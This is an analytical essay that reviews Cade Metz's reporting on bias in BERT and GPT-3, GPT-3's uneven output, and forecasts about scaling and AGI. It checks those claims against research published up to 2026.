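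A language model makes such text cheaper to write, but operators still have to find readers, and most of it reaches hardly anyone. CyberScoop reported on Doppelganger, another Russian operation, whose articles had scored high on AI-detection tools. An analyst who followed the accounts posting them saw at most "a handful or so of views per post".

### Bias in BERT

Metz's November 2019 article is about a harm that can arise even when no one uses a model to spread propaganda. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and Metz wrote that it could pick up old prejudices "in the way a child mimics the bad behavior of his parents."

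Metz's main example came from the computer scientist Robert Munro, who gave BERT 100 English words, among them "jewelry", "baby", "horses" and "money". BERT associated every word except "mom" more with men than with women.

A test of this kind compares the probabilities that a network gives to male and female words in the same place in a sentence. The result depends both on the word being tested and on how common the male and female words are in general. Suppose a network makes the male word three times as likely as the female one in an average sentence, but only one and a half times as likely when the sentence mentions jewelry. A simple count would class jewelry as male, although the network associates it with women. Munro's 99 out of 100 is therefore good evidence that BERT favours men by default, but weak evidence of how it treats the particular words. The default still matters, because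 software that uses BERT to fill a gap would choose the man almost every time.

Munro also found that language services Google and Amazon sold to businesses recognised "his" as a pronoun but not "hers". This is harder to dispute than his first finding because it is simply an error. Amazon fixed it after Munro pointed it out, and Google said it was working on it.

The other striking case came from Primer, a San Francisco start-up that had used BERT to build a tool for judging whether headlines and tweets were positive or negative. The tool almost always judged text containing the word "Trump" to be negative, however flattering it was. Businesses use such tools to inform stock trades, so the bias could do harm. John Bohannon, Primer's director of science, noticed the problem after training the tool, and the bias could have come from BERT or from Primer's own training examples. Metz doesn't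 separate the two, though the remedies would differ, because Primer could replace its own examples in a few days but couldn't retrain BERT on a different library.

### Bias in GPT-3

A year later the problem was easier to show, because GPT-3 writes whole sentences. Jerome Pesenti, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called it "unsafe" and pointed to the sexist and racist text it produced when asked about women, Black people, Jews and the Holocaust. Metz reported that OpenAI had built filters to warn of toxic language, but he called them "merely Band-Aids" on a problem that nobody really knew how to fix.

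He also wrote that GPT-3 associates atheism with "cool" and "correct" and Islam with "terrorism". These words come from a table in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues had the network complete openings such as "Christians are" 800 times each, then listed the ten words that appeared unusually often for each religion. The list for atheism also includes "mad", "defensive", "complaining" and "arrogant", and the list for Islam also includes "charities" and "fasting". Christianity's list includes "ignorant" and "judgmental". Metz picked the two most flattering words from the atheism list and the worst from the Islam list. Words like "violent" and "terrorist" did appear more often with Islam than with other religions, but the contrast with atheism mostly comes from his selection.

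Word counts also don't show how a sentence uses the words. A sentence in which Muslims condemn terrorism adds to the count just as an insult does. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that, in their results on race, a passage about slavery would lower the score for Black people because the subject is grim.

They measured gender more directly. For 388 occupations, they gave GPT-3 an opening such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of female and male words:

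bias = average over occupations of log [P(female) / P(male)]

A score of zero would mean no preference for male or female words. GPT-3 scored −1.11, which makes a male word about three times as likely as a female one if the logarithm is natural. When the opening described the person as "competent", the score fell to −2.14, which makes a male word about eight and a half times as likely on the same assumption. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective. Metz didn't use this result. It is better evidence than the religion lists because only one word in the sentence changes.

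GPT-3's association of detectives with men doesn't predict all its behaviour. In another test, it had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. When the right answer was the person with the named occupation, it was correct for 81.7% of the female pronouns and 76.7% of the male ones.

Developers have since trained their chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, which goes deeper than adding a filter. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight such models. They could pass tests that asked about prejudice openly, but their word associations still showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Those models are now older than the leading ones, but the result gives some support to Metz's remark about Band-Aids, because training had changed what the models would say about groups of people more than it had changed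 their underlying associations.

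## GPT-3: striking samples, frequent failures and the prospect of progress

In *Meet GPT-3*, which The New York Times published in November 2020, Metz first shows what had impressed the people trying GPT-3, then explains why their examples prove less than they seem to. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who helped build the system, supply most of the enthusiasm, but Amodei also doubts that the method can go much further. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, finds GPT-3 surprising and hard to make sense of. Mark Riedl, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, praises its fluency but says it has no plan or goal. Colin Allen, who studies the minds of animals and machines at the University of Pittsburgh, explains why people overrate it.

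### An imitation and an app

The feature opens with Mckay Wrigley, a 23-year-old programmer from Salt Lake City. He gave GPT-3 the name of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and the topic of creativity, then asked how we become more creative. When Wrigley posted the answer on Twitter, Kaufman replied that it "definitely sounds like something I would say".

Kaufman is a good judge of his own style, but he was judging a single paragraph that Wrigley had chosen to post. A paragraph can also sound like a psychologist and still be wrong about creativity. When Kaufman later chatted with the imitation himself, he was much less impressed.

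The second example is better evidence. Jordan Singer designed smartphone apps at the payments company Square, using a design program called Figma. He got GPT-3 to do some of this work through few-shot prompting:

1. He typed a plain English description of an app, together with the Figma code for it.
2. He added several more descriptions, each with its matching code.
3. He typed a new description with no code, such as an app for posting and viewing photos.
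4. GPT-3 continued the pattern by writing the missing code.

Metz wrote that when Singer "was done, GPT-3 could write such code on its own," which wrongly suggests that the model had permanently learned the skill. GPT-3 kept nothing from the examples, so Singer had to include them in the input each time.

The code was sometimes flawed but typically worked after "a tweak or two". Singer could check this by looking at the result, so his example is better evidence than Kaufman's tweet. The task was still modest, since Figma is for laying out an app's screens, and a working photo service needs much more software. Singer told other designers that GPT-3 didn't threaten their careers yet, and that getting "70 percent of the way there" would spare them tedious work.

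### Half the time

In the second half, Metz wrote that GPT-3 "fails about as often as it succeeds". He didn't say which tasks he meant, what the prompts were or what counted as success. His most specific example was that ten paragraphs in Kaufman's style might include five convincing ones. In the On Tech interview that week, he said that if he asked for a speech in the style of President Trump, "maybe five out of 10 times" the result wouldn't make sense or would need editing.

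These are round numbers, hedged with "might" and "maybe". Even if Metz had generated exactly ten speeches and rejected five, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 19% to 81%. The failure rate also depends on the length of the text. If each paragraph is convincing half the time, independently of the others, all three paragraphs of a three-paragraph text will be convincing one time in eight.

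The success rate depends even more on the task. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered 71.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly when it had examples to follow, but did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. They also noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. So "half" is best read as the impression of a reporter who had used the system a lot. It was useful to readers who had seen only the samples on Twitter, where the success rate looked close to 100%.

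Metz asked whether a tool that is right half the time could satisfy professionals. That depends on how quickly they can spot a failure. Suppose a person needs *w* minutes to do a job and *c* minutes to check an attempt by the machine, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The person will check 1/*p* attempts on average before finding a good one, so the machine saves time if

*c* / *p* < *w*

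When *p* is one half, checking the output must take less than half as long as doing the job in order to save time. Singer could see at a glance whether a screen looked right, but an editor who had to verify every fact in a machine-written news story might save no time.

Metz also wrote that GPT-3's conversation breaks down after a few exchanges, when it can't "remember" what it said seconds before. GPT-3 probably still had the earlier words in its input but seems to have used them badly. The input holds about 1,500 words, or roughly ten minutes of talk, so it should still include the start of a short conversation unless long examples have crowded it out. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages.

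He says people overlook all this because of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read human understanding into a program that produces fluent text. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, an automated psychotherapist that mostly turned the user's statements into questions. Many people confided in it anyway. "People get sucked in," Allen told Metz, "even if they know they are being sucked in."

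This explanation fits the reaction to chatbots and blog posts well, but Metz also applied it to GPT-3's computer code, where it explains much less. A charitable reader can find meaning in a vague paragraph about creativity, but code that only looks right won't run.

### The love stories

On the same day, The New York Times published *When A.I. Falls in Love*, which let readers see GPT-3's failures for themselves. Metz gave it short prompts and printed the results with titles added but otherwise unedited. One prompt asked for a column in the style of Modern Love, the paper's series of personal essays, about how a woman named Frances met her husband Dean. Metz printed two of the dozens that GPT-3 wrote.

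The first is surprisingly good. A woman whose fiancé has died drives to a singles bar, sits outside in her car for 15 minutes and goes home. She does this for a couple of weeks before she dares to go in. She asks a man to have a drink with her, but he doesn't drink, and after an awkward exchange he settles for a glass of water. The story never mentions Frances, Dean or a marriage, so it doesn't quite do what the prompt asked, but a reader could easily miss that.

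In the second, the narrator is a single mother at first, but a few lines later she tells Dean that she is married. They go out for dinner, then for drinks, then for "dinner and drinks", and GPT-3 repeats that phrase until the text ends. The loop probably comes from the same ability that Singer used, since each repetition strengthens the pattern that GPT-3 is continuing.

Metz also had GPT-3 write about itself. The text, produced in 2020, predicts that chatbots will be able to chat "by 2020" and that over five million jobs will be lost while the number of jobs keeps increasing.

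This was a fairer way to present GPT-3 than most people managed at the time, because Metz printed a bad failure and disclosed that there were dozens of stories. But readers still can't tell how often GPT-3 wrote a good one. Suppose it wrote 36 and each had only a 5% chance of being coherent. The chance of getting at least one coherent story would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

Metz warned in On Tech that people overrate such technologies by "cherry-picking the successful experiments and ignoring the mistakes". He did report a failure, but he chose both it and the success, and left out the ordinary stories in between. The GPT-3 paper promised a collection of 500 unselected samples, a simple way to avoid this problem.

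### Whether a language model plans

Riedl's criticism was that GPT-3 "does not plan out what it is going to say." But a network can work out something about a later word before writing it, even though writing one token at a time seems to imply that it doesn't plan. Training encourages such anticipation, since information about how a sentence will continue makes the next word easier to predict.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model some four years newer than GPT-3. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it had written any of the second line, they found activity inside the network that stood for "rabbit", and the second line ended with that word. When they suppressed the activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in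 "habit".

The second step makes this convincing, because changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it. It shows that a model can predict word by word and still plan, which most readers of Riedl's remark would have doubted. It doesn't prove him wrong about GPT-3, and planning one line of verse is much simpler than planning an essay.

Riedl also said that GPT-3 doesn't really have a goal, and its builders largely agreed. Brown and colleagues wrote that useful systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions.

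### "Juice" and the other ingredients

Amodei told Metz that OpenAI could still improve the technique by using more processing power to analyse more data, but that the approach might be close to running out of "juice". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training in the tens of millions of dollars. Amodei said further progress would take new ideas: "We have this one ingredient. But other ingredients are required as well."

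The GPT-3 paper, which Amodei co-wrote, is more specific about how models might improve. It suggests learning from human judgments, training with reinforcement learning and adding images. Metz could have included these suggestions, which would have been the best forecast in the article.

Developers went on to use all three. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Neither idea was entirely new. In July 2019, Metz had described reinforcement learning as "extreme trial and error" when he explained how OpenAI's software had learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play.

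The evidence on "juice" came much later, in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss described earlier, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

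For several years Amodei looked right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%.

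Then progress in pretraining sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts it, though the sample of code is small. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. If so, the jump is less remarkable, but it counts even more heavily against Amodei's worry, because pretraining could still have produced gains that OpenAI had missed.

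His phrase "more data" also needs a correction, because choosing and cleaning the text mattered as well as having more of it. In small-scale experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better collections of text made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Some sceptics had feared a worse problem than scaling running out. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* considers the possibility that most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small reduction in loss, which no feasible model would achieve. That hasn't happened. A drop of 0.15 from GPT-4's loss was enough for models to produce new mathematics, though reinforcement learning surely helped. Amodei was therefore right that other ingredients would matter a great deal, but wrong, or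 at least several years early, about scaling running out.

### Coding and the last little bit

In On Tech, Metz said GPT-3 might usefully take over the "repetitive, boring parts of writing software programs." But he compared language models to self-driving cars, which had improved dramatically, though "the last little bit of improvement to reach human capability is very difficult."

Metz thought GPT-3 failed about half the time at writing a paragraph. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also uses a 50% success rate, but specifies the tasks and what counts as success. It measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours,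 or more than three working days, for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They found it doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so the final stretch of progress wasn't especially slow there. The comparison with cars fails because a car has to get nearly everything right the first time, whereas a programmer can run the code, see it fail and try again. Reinforcement learning benefits from this too, since a program can check millions of attempts.

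The comparison with cars is stronger for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score work too, so the last stretch of progress may be slower on such work but still much faster than it was for cars.

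In 2020, the newsletter's writer asked Metz whether the two of them would still have writing jobs in ten years. Metz said he wasn't worried in the short term, but that "you can see the trend."

### General intelligence

Metz made his boldest forecast before GPT-3, in July 2019, when he described OpenAI's aim of building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "outrageously lofty". In the surviving copy, The Sunday Guardian's *With $1 billion from Microsoft*, he defined AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. He wrote, without citing a survey, that most experts thought it was decades or even centuries away, "if it arrives at all". Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute told him, "We are no closer to AGI than we have ever been". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "too big a problem" and preferred to work on something he could see how to solve.

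Etzioni's remark now looks the most mistaken. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 five months earlier, and the systems that now do days of programming work descend from it. GPT-2 very likely brought AGI closer, whatever AGI turns out to require.

The forecast of decades is harder to judge. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. METR's results on judgment mean that AGI isn't here yet by Metz's own definition. But a forecast of "centuries" already looks very poor, and "decades" will be right only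 if the remaining gaps close far more slowly than gaps have closed since 2019.

Metz returned to the question in the Times in May 2025, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. His case had changed little. In 2020 he told On Tech that "Humans do far more than pattern matching", and in 2025 he reported that many scientists thought AGI would need a new idea beyond networks that "merely find patterns in data". He also cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of respondents from a long-established society of AI researchers thought current methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. This is better support than he offered in 2019, although the survey question was about methods, not dates.

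However, the description of those methods was out of date. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told Metz that developers were building things that "predict the next most likely word". That describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, even through words nobody would have thought likely. Metz also wrote that machines "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before", but within eighteen months OpenAI's models had proved the long-open local smoothing conjecture.

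His doubts about general ability have more support. Even Sutskever, who had praised GPT-3 highly in 2020, argued in late 2025 that language models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", a remark that appears in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.
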